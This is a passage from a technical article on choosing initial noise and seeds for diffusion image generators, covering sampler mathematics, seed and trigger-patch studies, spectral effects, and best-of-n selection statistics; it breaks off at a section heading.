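# Initial-noise optimization and search over seeds in image generation

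## How diffusion models turn random noise into images

Initial-noise optimization is a group of methods for improving an image generator's output by choosing the random numbers it starts from, without changing the model's weights. The generators are mostly diffusion models, the type behind Stable Diffusion, FLUX and many other text-to-image systems. A diffusion model starts with an array of random Gaussian numbers, the *initial noise*, and turns it in steps into a picture that fits a written prompt. The same prompt with a different array gives a different picture, and some of these pictures are plainly better than others. Ordinarily, the user supplies the prompt and the software draws the noise at random (*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, 2026).

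### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which later image models built. Training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws an array $\varepsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

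The coefficient $a_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is a slightly grainy picture and $x_{1000}$ is practically pure noise. A neural network predicts $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. The network therefore learns only to estimate what part of a noisy picture is noise.

To generate an image, a procedure called the *sampler* starts from pure noise, written here as $z$, and runs the network to estimate the noise. It removes some of that noise and repeats the process at the next lower noise level. In Ho and colleagues' version, the sampler also adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise after every step except the last, and it takes 1,000 steps to finish one image.

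Many newer models use a training variant called flow matching, as do all the models in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026). The mixture follows a straight line, $x_s = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,\varepsilon$, with $s$ running from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise), and the network predicts the line's direction, $v = \varepsilon - x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $s=1$ and moves against that direction in small steps, $x_{s'} = x_s + (s'-s)\,v$. One step would be enough if the learned paths were straight, but the lines between noise arrays and training images cross, and where they cross the network can only predict an average direction. This bends the learned paths, as Mao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), and a sampler that takes too few steps doesn't follow them accurately.

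### Latents, prompts and the decoder

Most text-to-image models run this process on a compressed version of the image, called a *latent*, instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. They then trained the diffusion model on latents alone. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Early versions of Stable Diffusion kept four numbers in each cell of the grid, so their initial noise was an array of 16,384 numbers. The sampler works only on this small array, and the decoder runs once at the end.

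A text encoder, which is a language network, turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into a vector. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the generator uses these vectors through *cross-attention*. For each region of the image, it computes a weight for each word and draws information from the words in proportion to their weights. The array of weights, called a *cross-attention map*, shows how strongly each region responds to each word, and some methods for choosing noise rely on it.

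### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

Whether the initial noise settles the picture depends on the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a family of samplers, all usable with the same trained network, that differ in how much fresh noise they add. Write $\hat\varepsilon$ for the network's noise estimate at step $t$ and $\hat x_0$ for the clean image which that estimate implies. One step is then

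$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\varepsilon + \sigma_t\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is a new Gaussian array. The first term is the current guess at the finished image. The second puts back enough of the estimated noise to reach the next level, and the third is new randomness. One particular setting of $\sigma_t$ gives the sampler of Ho and colleagues. With $\sigma_t = 0$ the new randomness vanishes, and the result is DDIM, a *deterministic* sampler: image = $G(z, \text{prompt})$, where $G$ stands for the whole chain of steps and the decoder.

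Song and colleagues ran DDIM from the same starting array $z$ with different numbers of steps. Images made in 20 steps often differed from those made in 1,000 only in small details. They also blended two starting arrays and got images that changed coherently from one subject to the other, so nearby arrays tend to give related images. The *stochastic* sampler of Ho and colleagues produced very different images from the same starting array.

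Under a stochastic sampler, a starting array $z$ that produced a good image once may produce a poor one the next time, because the noise added during sampling is different. To avoid this, *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a deterministic sampler when searching for good starting noise, so $z$ is the only source of variation. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows a stochastic sampler but treats the initial array and all the later ones as one long noise vector, which also determines the image completely. With a 50-step sampler, this means choosing 51 arrays instead of one.

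A *seed* is an integer that a user gives to a random number generator, which expands it into a particular array of noise. Reusing a seed can reproduce a result, though other software or hardware may expand the same integer differently. Consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, give unrelated arrays, so a person working with seeds can only try one after another. Changing every entry of an array slightly, however, gives a new array close to the old one, and every method more elaborate than trying seeds depends on this.

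### What one image costs

The compute needed to generate an image is usually measured in *function evaluations*, or NFEs, each of which is one pass through the generating network. Mao and colleagues trace how the number per image fell from 1,000 in the original method to tens with deterministic samplers, and then to a handful or just one with specially trained models. Ma and colleagues describe gains in quality that flatten after a few dozen steps, which is why they spend additional compute on the choice of noise. NFE counts are comparable only within one model, since a pass through a large network takes more compute than a pass through a small one. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that Qwen Image 2.1, which has 7 billion parameters, makes an image in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Trying a hundred seeds at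 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes.

*Classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, roughly doubles the count. During training the developer blanks out the prompt at random for a share of the images, so a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

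$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon(x_t, \text{prompt}) - w\,\varepsilon(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ improves the quality of individual images but reduces the variety among them. This also matters when choosing the noise, because a selector has less to choose from when images vary less from one $z$ to another. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$, so "guidance 1" there means no guidance.

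*One-step models* generate an image in a single pass. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) retrained a copy of a diffusion model, called the student, to produce a finished image in one to four passes. They trained a second network to distinguish the student's images from real photographs, and trained the student to produce images that this network would mistake for real ones. The student's images also had to match the results when the original model, kept frozen, denoised noised versions of them. In a user study, people preferred the larger one-step student to every competitor except SDXL, the model it came from. With four steps, they preferred it to SDXL as well, at 512 × 512 pixels. The student needs no guidance when it generates images. A seed also kept its general layout whether the student took one, two or four steps, so a one-step image can serve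 as a preview of a four-step one. The initial noise determines the result of a single pass, but it may not determine the result of several, because some distilled models add noise again between passes, as *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) describes.

### The common problem

Nearly all the methods attack one optimization problem. Given a generator $G$, a prompt, and a function $r$ that scores an image,

$$\text{find } z \text{ that maximizes } r\big(G(z, \text{prompt}),\, \text{prompt}\big)$$

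with the weights of $G$ frozen and $z$ close to a standard Gaussian. Tang and colleagues state it in almost this form, and so do Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, a method that adjusts the noise of one-step models.

The condition on $z$ is there because training prepared the network only for Gaussian noise. An array that looks statistically like a draw from that distribution is *in distribution*, and the network's output becomes unreliable as an array drifts away from it. Another reason to limit the search is that the score only approximates what people would think of the picture. A strong enough search finds images that score well because of the scorer's errors, which is called *verifier hacking*. Eyring and colleagues say they do not want the true maximum, and they stop after at most 50 steps of improvement.

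Preference fine-tuning is also meant to raise this score, but it changes the model's weights instead of the noise, so that images generated from random $z$ score higher on average. A developer has to fine-tune once for each scoring function. Choosing the noise takes extra time for every image, but Tang and colleagues value it because it works with any prompt and any score without retraining.

People have approached the problem in four ways. The simplest, called *best-of-n* or random search, is to draw $n$ arrays, make an image from each, score the images and keep the best. A structured search starts from one array, tries its neighbours, moves to the best of them and repeats, using only the scores. If the score is differentiable, a computer can calculate how to change each number in $z$ to raise the score, and follow that gradient. Finally, a developer can train a separate network in advance,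 called a *noise refiner*, to map random noise to better noise, which adds little computation at generation time.

Methods that follow gradients can evaluate the initial noise without scoring the finished image. The overview in *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) covers both ReNO, which uses image scores, and InitNO, which evaluates the noise by the attention responses in the first few denoising steps.

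### Verifiers

A *verifier* is any function that scores a generated image during a search. CLIPScore, one of the oldest in use, is based on CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, so that the vectors for an image and its own text are close together. CLIPScore measures how close an image's vector is to the prompt's. It tests whether the image matches the prompt's subject matter, and it isn't based on human ratings of image quality.

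LAION, an open-data group, trained its aesthetic predictor on people's ratings of how good pictures look. The predictor's only input is the image, so an attractive picture scores well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

*Reward models* are meant to cover both. Their developers showed people several images made from the same prompt, asked which they preferred, and trained a network to give the preferred image the higher score. ImageReward builds on BLIP, an image-and-language network, and was trained on annotators' ratings and rankings of images for prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. The annotators considered fit to the prompt, looks and harmlessness. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from a large version of CLIP. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a set of choices that users of a web application made between pairs of images. HPSv2 was trained on the preferences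 of annotators who compared images from many generators.

The newest kind of verifier is a general vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images, prompted to act as a judge. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, grade pictures from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality, and averaged the grades. Such a judge can apply any criterion a user can describe. If it runs behind a company's interface, it returns a score but no gradient, so gradient methods cannot use it directly.

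The verifiers score images on different scales. For the model FLUX.1-dev without search, Ma and colleagues report an average of 5.79 from the aesthetic predictor, 0.71 from CLIPScore, 0.97 from ImageReward and 84.29 from Gemini. They combine the first three by ranking the candidate images under each verifier and averaging the ranks. Eyring and colleagues instead add up weighted scores.

### Benchmarks

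To compare methods, researchers run them on fixed lists of prompts. GenEval has short prompts that name objects with a number, a colour or a position, and an object detector checks whether the image matches the prompt. T2I-CompBench tests similar things in more complicated scenes, using a question-answering network to check that colours, shapes and textures belong to the right objects, and a detector to check where the objects are. DrawBench is a list of 200 prompts in 11 categories, meant to be difficult and varied, and researchers choose the grading method themselves. That choice matters because a method that picks images by their ImageReward score will naturally do well on ImageReward. Ma and colleagues therefore look mainly at verifiers not used in the search, and at Gemini's grades.

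The Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores a whole set of images rather than a single one. An image-recognition network converts each generated image and each image in a set of real ones into a list of features. FID compares the mean and covariance of the two collections, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, Song and colleagues measured an FID of 13.36 for their deterministic sampler with 10 steps and 4.04 with 1,000. Their reimplementation of the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues scored 41.07 and 4.73 at the same step counts. Because FID compares covariance, it is also sensitive to a loss of variety, so a selector that always picks the same safe kind of image can raise each image's individual score and still make the set's FID worse.

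## What the initial noise decides about an image

Choosing the initial noise is worthwhile only if the noise changes the image in ways people care about. Any method more elaborate than trying different seeds also needs some pattern in the noise to use. Most research on both points dates from 2023 and 2024 and used versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Good and bad seeds

In the largest study, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), researchers ran each of 1,024 seeds (0 to 1,023) on 22,512 prompts with two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step SDXL Turbo, generating about 46 million images. Most prompts were detailed captions that a vision-language model wrote for photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

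A seed leaves a detectable mark on its images. A classifier trained on 9,000 images per seed identified the seed behind new images with 99.99% accuracy for SD 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. It's unclear what the classifier relied on, since highlighting the image regions that influenced it revealed no pattern a person could interpret. The accuracy alone doesn't show that seeds matter to users, because a network can detect marks that no viewer would notice.

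Some differences between seeds are easy to see. Certain SD 2.0 seeds tended to give grayscale images whatever the prompt, and others added dark bars or a picture frame around the edges. Certain SDXL Turbo seeds often put white sky at the top. The researchers also tried short prompts such as "a round bowl" and "a pale bowl". For a given seed, the bowl's position, size and distance stayed about the same when the adjective changed.

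To compare quality, they computed an FID for every seed from 10,000 of its images, one per prompt. The best SD 2.0 seed, number 469, scored 21.60 and the worst, number 696, scored 31.97. Both this ranking and one by the reward model HPSv2 held up well on a second set of 10,000 prompts, so the good seeds' results were not just due to the particular prompts used.

The gap in FID overstates the value of choosing a seed. Ten thousand images from a single seed share a layout and style, and FID penalizes a lack of variety, so part of the gap probably reflects how little each seed's images vary. When the researchers drew at random from a pool of 65 seeds that had done well on both measures, FID on new prompts was 19.05, compared with 19.33 for ordinary random seeds. Both figures are better than that of the best single seed. For SDXL Turbo, a similar pool improved FID from 24.86 to 24.21. Using a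 list of generally good seeds requires no extra computation once someone has made it, but these gains are small.

In the same study, the researchers started a 40-step DDIM run with seed 0 and switched to seed 1 partway through, then tried the reverse. Wherever they switched, the image looked the same as without the switch. DDIM is normally deterministic, in which case the second seed had nothing to change. The experiment would then not show that the first noise matters far more than noise added later, though the study is sometimes cited for this. Song and colleagues found that later noise can matter a great deal with a stochastic sampler.

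### How layout affects correctness

Seeds also differ in how often their images match the prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 480 images with each of five seeds, from prompts for four objects of one kind in various settings. A vision-language model counted the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images, and the others in 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3%. If the seeds were equally good, differences this large would occur about once in 8,000 tries. On kinds of objects not in the first test, the best seed was right 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%.

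Li and colleagues attribute the difference to layout. They averaged the cross-attention maps for the object's word over 64 images per seed, and found that the areas where objects tended to appear differed from seed to seed. Seed 50 usually placed two objects side by side along a diagonal, with room for both, and 14 of 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into a small area, where they merged or went missing, and only 3 images were correct. Other seeds tended to produce a two-by-two grid, which suits "four coins", or a vertical arrangement, which suits "on top of".

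They also made 1,200 images from random seeds and found that the attention maps of correct and incorrect images formed separate clusters. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an image of two boats will have attention in two places whatever caused them to appear. The comparison between seeds is more convincing, since the noise was fixed before the model received any prompt.

A developer can search for seeds that produce layouts suited to a task. Li and colleagues tested 100 seeds, generating 60 images per seed for each number of objects from two to six (30,000 images in all), and kept the three best seeds for each number. On 600 new prompts, these seeds raised SD 2.1's counting accuracy from 37.5% to 43.0%. For prompts about position, such as "a dove on top of a basketball", accuracy rose from 17.8% to 23.4%. PixArt-α, a model with a different architecture, improved from 34.3%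 to 40.3% on counting.

Nearly all of SD 2.1's improvement in counting came from prompts for three objects (43.3% to 62.5%) and four (29.2% to 39.2%), while accuracy barely changed for two, five and six. The overall figure is also noisy. Accuracy was 43.0% with the top three seeds, 37.8% with the top ten, and 42.0% with the top twenty. If the ranking were precise, the top ten would not do worse than the top twenty. With 600 test prompts, chance alone shifts these percentages by about two points.

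Using three seeds limits the user to a few layouts, so Li and colleagues also tried to teach the model to use good layouts with any seed. They generated 2,400 images from the good seeds and fine-tuned SD 2.1 on them, changing only the layers that compute attention weights. With random seeds, the fine-tuned model counted correctly 48.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on images from random seeds gave 41.8%, so the choice of seed accounts for much of this gain. They then corrected the captions, so an image of three apples was labelled "three apples" even if the prompt had asked for four. This raised accuracy to 51.3% with images from good seeds and 49.2% with images from random ones, narrowing the difference to about two points.

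### Patches that attract objects

A seed fixes the whole noise array, but the tendencies seem to come from individual parts of it. In *Guided Image Synthesis via Initial Image Editing in Diffusion Model*, Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts such as "a bus and a cat" and "a bus and a dog". From the same noise, the bus usually appeared in the same place and looked much the same, whatever the other object was.

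They then redrew the random numbers in only one region. The picture changed in that region and stayed almost the same elsewhere. In one example this removed an extra third object, and in another it replaced a horse that had three forelegs. A satisfactory repair took four or five attempts on average.

Mao and colleagues attribute these tendencies to cross-attention, which at each step adds more of a word's features to the regions that already resemble it. A patch of noise that resembles "cat" slightly more than its surroundings therefore receives more cat features, which make it resemble a cat more and receive still more at the next step. An image can fail because the noise doesn't suit the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for two objects close together but the patches that most resemble them are far apart, the model is very unlikely to place them correctly.

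To test whether a patch's tendency depends on its numbers or its position, the researchers moved patches of the noise. They ran the network for one step and read off the attention map for a word, a 16 × 16 grid in which each value corresponds to a 4 × 4 patch. Then they swapped the patches with the highest values into the area where they wanted the object, and generated the image as usual. On 6,000 captions from MS-COCO, the share of objects that landed in the intended box rose from 12.1% to 21.6%. For large objects it rose from 39.4% to 54.2%, but for small ones only from 0.5% to 2.3%, since a small box has room for only a few patches. These results show that a patch keeps at least part of its tendency when it moves.

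*Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024) animates an image by shifting the noise. It explains that a convolutional network responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern lies on the grid. The noise has to move by whole cells, though, because shifting it by a fraction of a cell means averaging neighbouring values. This blurs the noise and makes neighbours correlated, so the array no longer resembles the noise the model was trained on and the image may become unrecognizable.

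Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, measured the effect of patches on a larger scale. They drew 20,000 noise arrays, generated images from each array with 25 prompts covering five kinds of objects, and used an object detector to locate the object in each image. For nearly 10% of the arrays, a sports ball appeared in almost the same spot under all five sports-ball prompts. They call the noise at such a spot a *trigger patch*. When they copied the strongest of these patches into unrelated noise, an object appeared at the new location in 44.5% of cases, compared with 8.5% when they inserted fresh random numbers with the same mean and variance.

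Next they trained an object detector on the noise to predict where an object would appear before the image was generated. It scored 0.325 on a standard scale from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of predicted boxes, while a well-known detector of the same type scores about 0.6 on real photographs. Because objects tend to sit near the centre of a picture, a detector could earn part of that score by learning only this tendency. To account for this, they trained another detector on labels shuffled between noise arrays, and it scored 0.201. The difference of 0.124 comes from information about position in the noise.

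When the detector also had to identify the object's class, its score fell to 0.091. Ban and colleagues conclude that a trigger patch determines where an object appears and the prompt determines which object it is. Mao and colleagues had said that patches favour particular content, but they measured this with the attention map for a word already in the prompt, so they didn't show that a patch favours cats over buses in general.

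A prompt can also contradict the noise. Ban and colleagues asked for an object "on the right side" and used noise with a strong trigger patch on the right or on the left. With the patch on the right, 63.5% of the images matched the prompt. When the patch was on the left, 35.0% matched the prompt and 32.5% matched the noise. Many of the rest were too ambiguous to classify. To avoid such conflicts, they redrew the noise until the detector's most likely position for the object was on the requested side. This raised the share of objects on the correct side from 57.1% to 83.6% without generating trial images. The prompts covered only left and right, which is about the easiest case for such an inaccurate detector.

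Ban and colleagues also found that the values in trigger patches differ statistically from those in random patches of the same arrays, and that the patches that fix an object's position most firmly differ the most. They also made trigger patches artificially. Patches of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 attracted an object 90% of the time. Patches with a faint, smooth wave mixed in attracted one 49% of the time. A stronger wave raised this to 81% but distorted the image.

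### Why the noise affects layout more than detail

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why smooth variations in the noise have so much influence in *Spectral Evolution Search*. Any array can be written as a sum of waves. Waves with a low *spatial frequency* change gradually across the grid, such as a slight rise from the left half to the right, while high-frequency waves change from cell to cell. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies at equal strength on average.

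They divided the frequencies into eight bands and added a small perturbation of the same overall size from one band at a time to SDXL's initial noise. Averaged over 100 prompts, the result changed most for the lowest band and steadily less towards the highest. In their example, a low-frequency perturbation rearranged the scene, while a high-frequency one made almost no visible difference.

The derivation follows one small perturbation through a deterministic sampler. Write the partly denoised latent as $x = \alpha\,x_0 + \sigma z$, where $x_0$ is the clean latent and $z$ the initial noise. During sampling $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0. Images have much more power in broad shapes than in fine detail, and their power at frequency $\omega$ roughly follows $P(\omega) \propto \omega^{-\beta}$. At that frequency, the ratio of signal to noise is

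$$\mathrm{SNR}(\omega) = \frac{\alpha^2 P(\omega)}{\sigma^2}$$

An ideal denoiser discards a frequency while noise dominates it and keeps it once the image dominates. As long as the ratio is below 1, the sampler therefore treats the perturbation as noise and shrinks it in proportion to $\sigma$. Once the ratio passes 1, the sampler treats the perturbation as part of the picture and enlarges it in proportion to $\alpha$. Let $\alpha_\omega$ and $\sigma_\omega$ be the values at the moment of the switch. The perturbation first shrinks by a factor of $\sigma_\omega$ and then grows by $1/\alpha_\omega$. At the switch the ratio is exactly 1, so $\sigma_\omega/\alpha_\omega = \sqrt{P(\omega)}$, and the total gain is

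$$G(\omega) \propto \frac{\sigma_\omega}{\alpha_\omega} = \sqrt{P(\omega)} \propto \omega^{-\beta/2}$$

The sampler has less time to shrink a perturbation to broad shapes than to fine detail, because broad shapes emerge from the noise earlier, while $\sigma$ is still large. Ye and colleagues measured $\beta \approx 1.29$ in SDXL's latents, which makes the gain fall as $\omega^{-0.65}$. Doubling the frequency then reduces the effect of a perturbation by about a third, and increasing the frequency eightfold leaves about a quarter of the effect.

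The derivation considers only perturbations small enough for the network to respond linearly, and it treats each frequency separately, although a real network mixes them. It also replaces the trained network with an ideal filter and the gradual transition from noise to signal with a sudden switch. The measurements on SDXL agree with the predicted curve, but they used perturbations of length 1, while the initial noise vector has a length of about 256 at SDXL's standard image size. Replacing one seed with another is a far bigger change. The derivation also doesn't include words or objects, so it can't explain why a bear tends to appear at a particular patch of noise. It does give a reason to limit a search to low frequencies, as Ye and colleagues go on to do.

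Older models have a second source of low-frequency influence. In the training formula of Ho and colleagues, $a_t$ is almost but not exactly 0 at the last step, so the noisiest training examples still contain a faint trace of the image. Averaging over a wide area cancels most of the random noise but not the trace. Over a 64 × 64 grid, the average of the noise is typically about 0.016, so a trace at a few percent of its original strength can still reveal the image's overall brightness, and the network learns to use this information.

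At generation time the noise contains no image, but the network still treats its chance average as a sign of brightness. That average is always close to zero, so the model has trouble making very dark or very bright pictures. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, Guttenberg, and Everaert and colleagues that found low-frequency information of this kind in the initial noise. Guttenberg's remedy was to add a random offset to the noise. In flow matching, the mixture at $s=1$ is pure noise, so this leak should not occur at the starting point. The argument of Ye and colleagues applies to both kinds of model.

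### Where a good seed stops working

The lists of good seeds that people share apply only to the setups in which someone tested them. The two seed studies ranked seeds separately for each model. A different model may encode images differently in its latents, so the same noise array can lead to an unrelated picture.

Changing the image size also changes the noise. A 512-pixel image starts from a 64 × 64 grid, and a 768-pixel image starts from a 96 × 96 grid. Even if the generator produces the same sequence of numbers, the rows have a different length, so values that formed a patch at one size are scattered at the other. The noise also depends on the random number generator. The seeds 469 and 696 are for the generator that the software library PyTorch runs on a graphics card. PyTorch's generator for ordinary processors turns the same integers into different arrays.

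Saving the array itself avoids these problems, but may still not reproduce the image exactly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, seed and starting latent the same and compared images generated alone with images generated in a batch. Graphics cards add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the rounding differs slightly. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave identical images, but with SDXL every batched image differed slightly from the one generated alone. Qwen-Image-2.1 showed visible changes in structure, while HiDream-O1 gave identical images at two of the three precisions tested and changed only in fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Changing the graphics card had effects of a similar size.

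The other image was usually just as good, and the test prompts included fine patterns that make small numerical changes easy to see. Still, someone who picks a seed from a batch of previews and reruns it alone can get a different picture from the one they chose.

### Do newer models depend less on the seed?

The seed studies used models from 2022 and 2023, and training since then has made some models much more reliable from one seed to the next. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version fine-tuned by Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of images for a prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. They ran both models on the 553 GenEval prompts with the same 32 seeds and a deterministic sampler. The share of correct images was 51% for the original model and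 91% for the fine-tuned version.

For most kinds of prompts, the original model could already produce a correct image from at least one seed. It did so within 32 seeds for 347 of 353 prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours. In these categories, one image from the fine-tuned model was as likely to be correct as at least one of 4 to 10 images from the original. According to Zhang and Liu, training changes the paths from noise to image so that seeds that used to fail now produce images like those from successful seeds. They expect this to also reduce the variety among images for the same prompt.

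Prompts about relative position were different because the problem lay in how the original model tended to arrange objects. It was right in 16% of its images, and for 31 of 100 such prompts none of the 32 seeds worked. The fine-tuned model got those 31 prompts right 93% of the time. Even with 128 seeds per prompt, the original model did not do as well as the fine-tuned model did with a single image, because choosing the noise only helps if the model can turn some noise into the desired image.

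Distillation can also make seeds matter less by reducing variety rather than improving the images. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports that SenseFlow, a fast student trained from FLUX.1-dev, had only about two thirds of its teacher's variety, measured by how much images differ in their visual features. A correction to the student recovered 89.8% of the gap. The loss therefore comes from how the student was trained, not from using few steps. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) supports this. Its modified training method produced a four-step student whose images varied more in layout and content from seed to seed than those of students trained in the usual way.

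Evidence from undistilled models is thinner. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which presents a method for rewriting prompts, tested FLUX-dev and another generator on more than a thousand prompts with five seeds, and the average scores hardly moved. But an average over that many prompts can stay level while individual images change a great deal, and the paper acknowledges that layout may vary. Ye and colleagues found that, without any search, scores varied about half as much across five seeds with FLUX.1-dev as with SDXL on three of five measures, including CLIPScore and ImageReward. However, they used different prompts for the two models, which may explain part of the difference.

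How much the seed matters also depends on the difficulty of the prompt. For prompts that gave two objects different colours, Zhang and Liu's fine-tuned model succeeded in 79% of its images, and at least one of 32 seeds worked for 98% of the prompts. For single-object prompts, it succeeded in 98% of its images, so choosing a better seed could improve the results very little.

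## Best-of-n: generating from many seeds and keeping the best image

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use the differences between seeds. It generates an image from each of $n$ independent initial noises, with the same prompt and settings, and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. If one image takes $T$ function evaluations, the procedure takes $nT$, plus $n$ runs of the verifier. The candidates don't depend on each other, so a user with enough graphics cards can generate them all at once. Because the method needs only finished images, it works with commercial models that don't let users set the noise. It also works with stochastic samplers, as long as the program saves the image and not just its starting noise.

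### How much the best of n improves

Suppose that the images a model makes for one prompt have normally distributed scores, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best of $n$ is then $\mu + e_n\sigma$, where

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one candidate scores below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that all the other candidates score lower, and the factor $n$ accounts for any of the candidates being the best. The integral gives $e_n$ = 1.54 for 10 images, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The expected gain is therefore 1.54 standard deviations from the first ten images, another 0.97 from the next ninety, and another 0.73 from the nine hundred after that. Real scores are not exactly normal, so measured curves differ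 somewhat from this one.

The spread $\sigma$ is the spread among images for the same prompt, so selection gains little from a model whose images hardly vary.

These figures also describe the verifier's score, which is not the same as quality. If the score and people's opinion of an image are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain in people's opinion is $\rho\,e_n$ standard deviations. With $\rho = 0.5$, choosing the image with the highest score out of 100 gains about 1.25 standard deviations, less than a perfect verifier would gain from ten images.

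Some prompts are better described as pass or fail, such as "four coins". If each image is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier always recognizes a correct image, the chance of success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each seed independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of producing an acceptable image, the chance of getting at least one is 30% with one image, 51% with two and 76% with four. A 95% chance takes 9 images at $p = 0.3$ and 299 at $p = 0.01$.

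The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using a benchmark's average for $p$ overestimates the chance of success. Zhang and Liu measured an average success rate of 16% per image for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts about relative position. If every prompt had that rate, 32 images would be enough for 99.6% of them. The actual figure was 69%, because the model nearly always fails on some of these prompts and often succeeds on others. If all 32 images for a prompt fail, $p$ is below 0.09 with 95% confidence, but the prompt may still be possible.

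To measure success at several values of $n$, researchers generate one larger batch of $N$ images and count the correct ones, $m$. The estimate is then

$$1-\binom{N-m}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $n$ images that contain no correct image. Averaging over every group keeps the result from depending on which group happens to be drawn.

A verifier that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on success. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of the correct images and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, and the program returns any image that it accepts. As $n$ grows, the chance of success approaches

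$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

and not 100%. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the ceiling is 79% for $p = 0.3$ but only 32% for $p = 0.05$. On hard prompts most of the accepted images are mistakes, and more seeds don't help.

### How far selection can shift the output

Best-of-n leaves the model alone, but the images that users receive follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary output. Let $P(x)$ be the probability density of an image $x$ under the model, and $F(x)$ the share of the model's images that score below $x$. The selected image has density

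$$Q(x) = n\,F(x)^{n-1}\,P(x)$$

The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\,(Q/P)$ over images drawn from $Q$. Here it equals $\log n + (n-1)$ times the average of $\log F$. For a selected image, $F$ behaves like the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that number is $-1/n$. This gives

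$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence equals the bound when no two images have the same score, and is smaller when there are ties. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.40 for 10 images, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000.

Since $F$ is never above 1, the density formula also shows that best-of-$n$ can make any kind of image at most $n$ times as common. If one in a million of a model's images has a defect that the verifier scores highly, best-of-100 returns an image with that defect for at most one in 10,000 prompts. Fine-tuning and gradient-based noise optimization have no such limit unless a developer adds one.

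### The verifier has to fit the task

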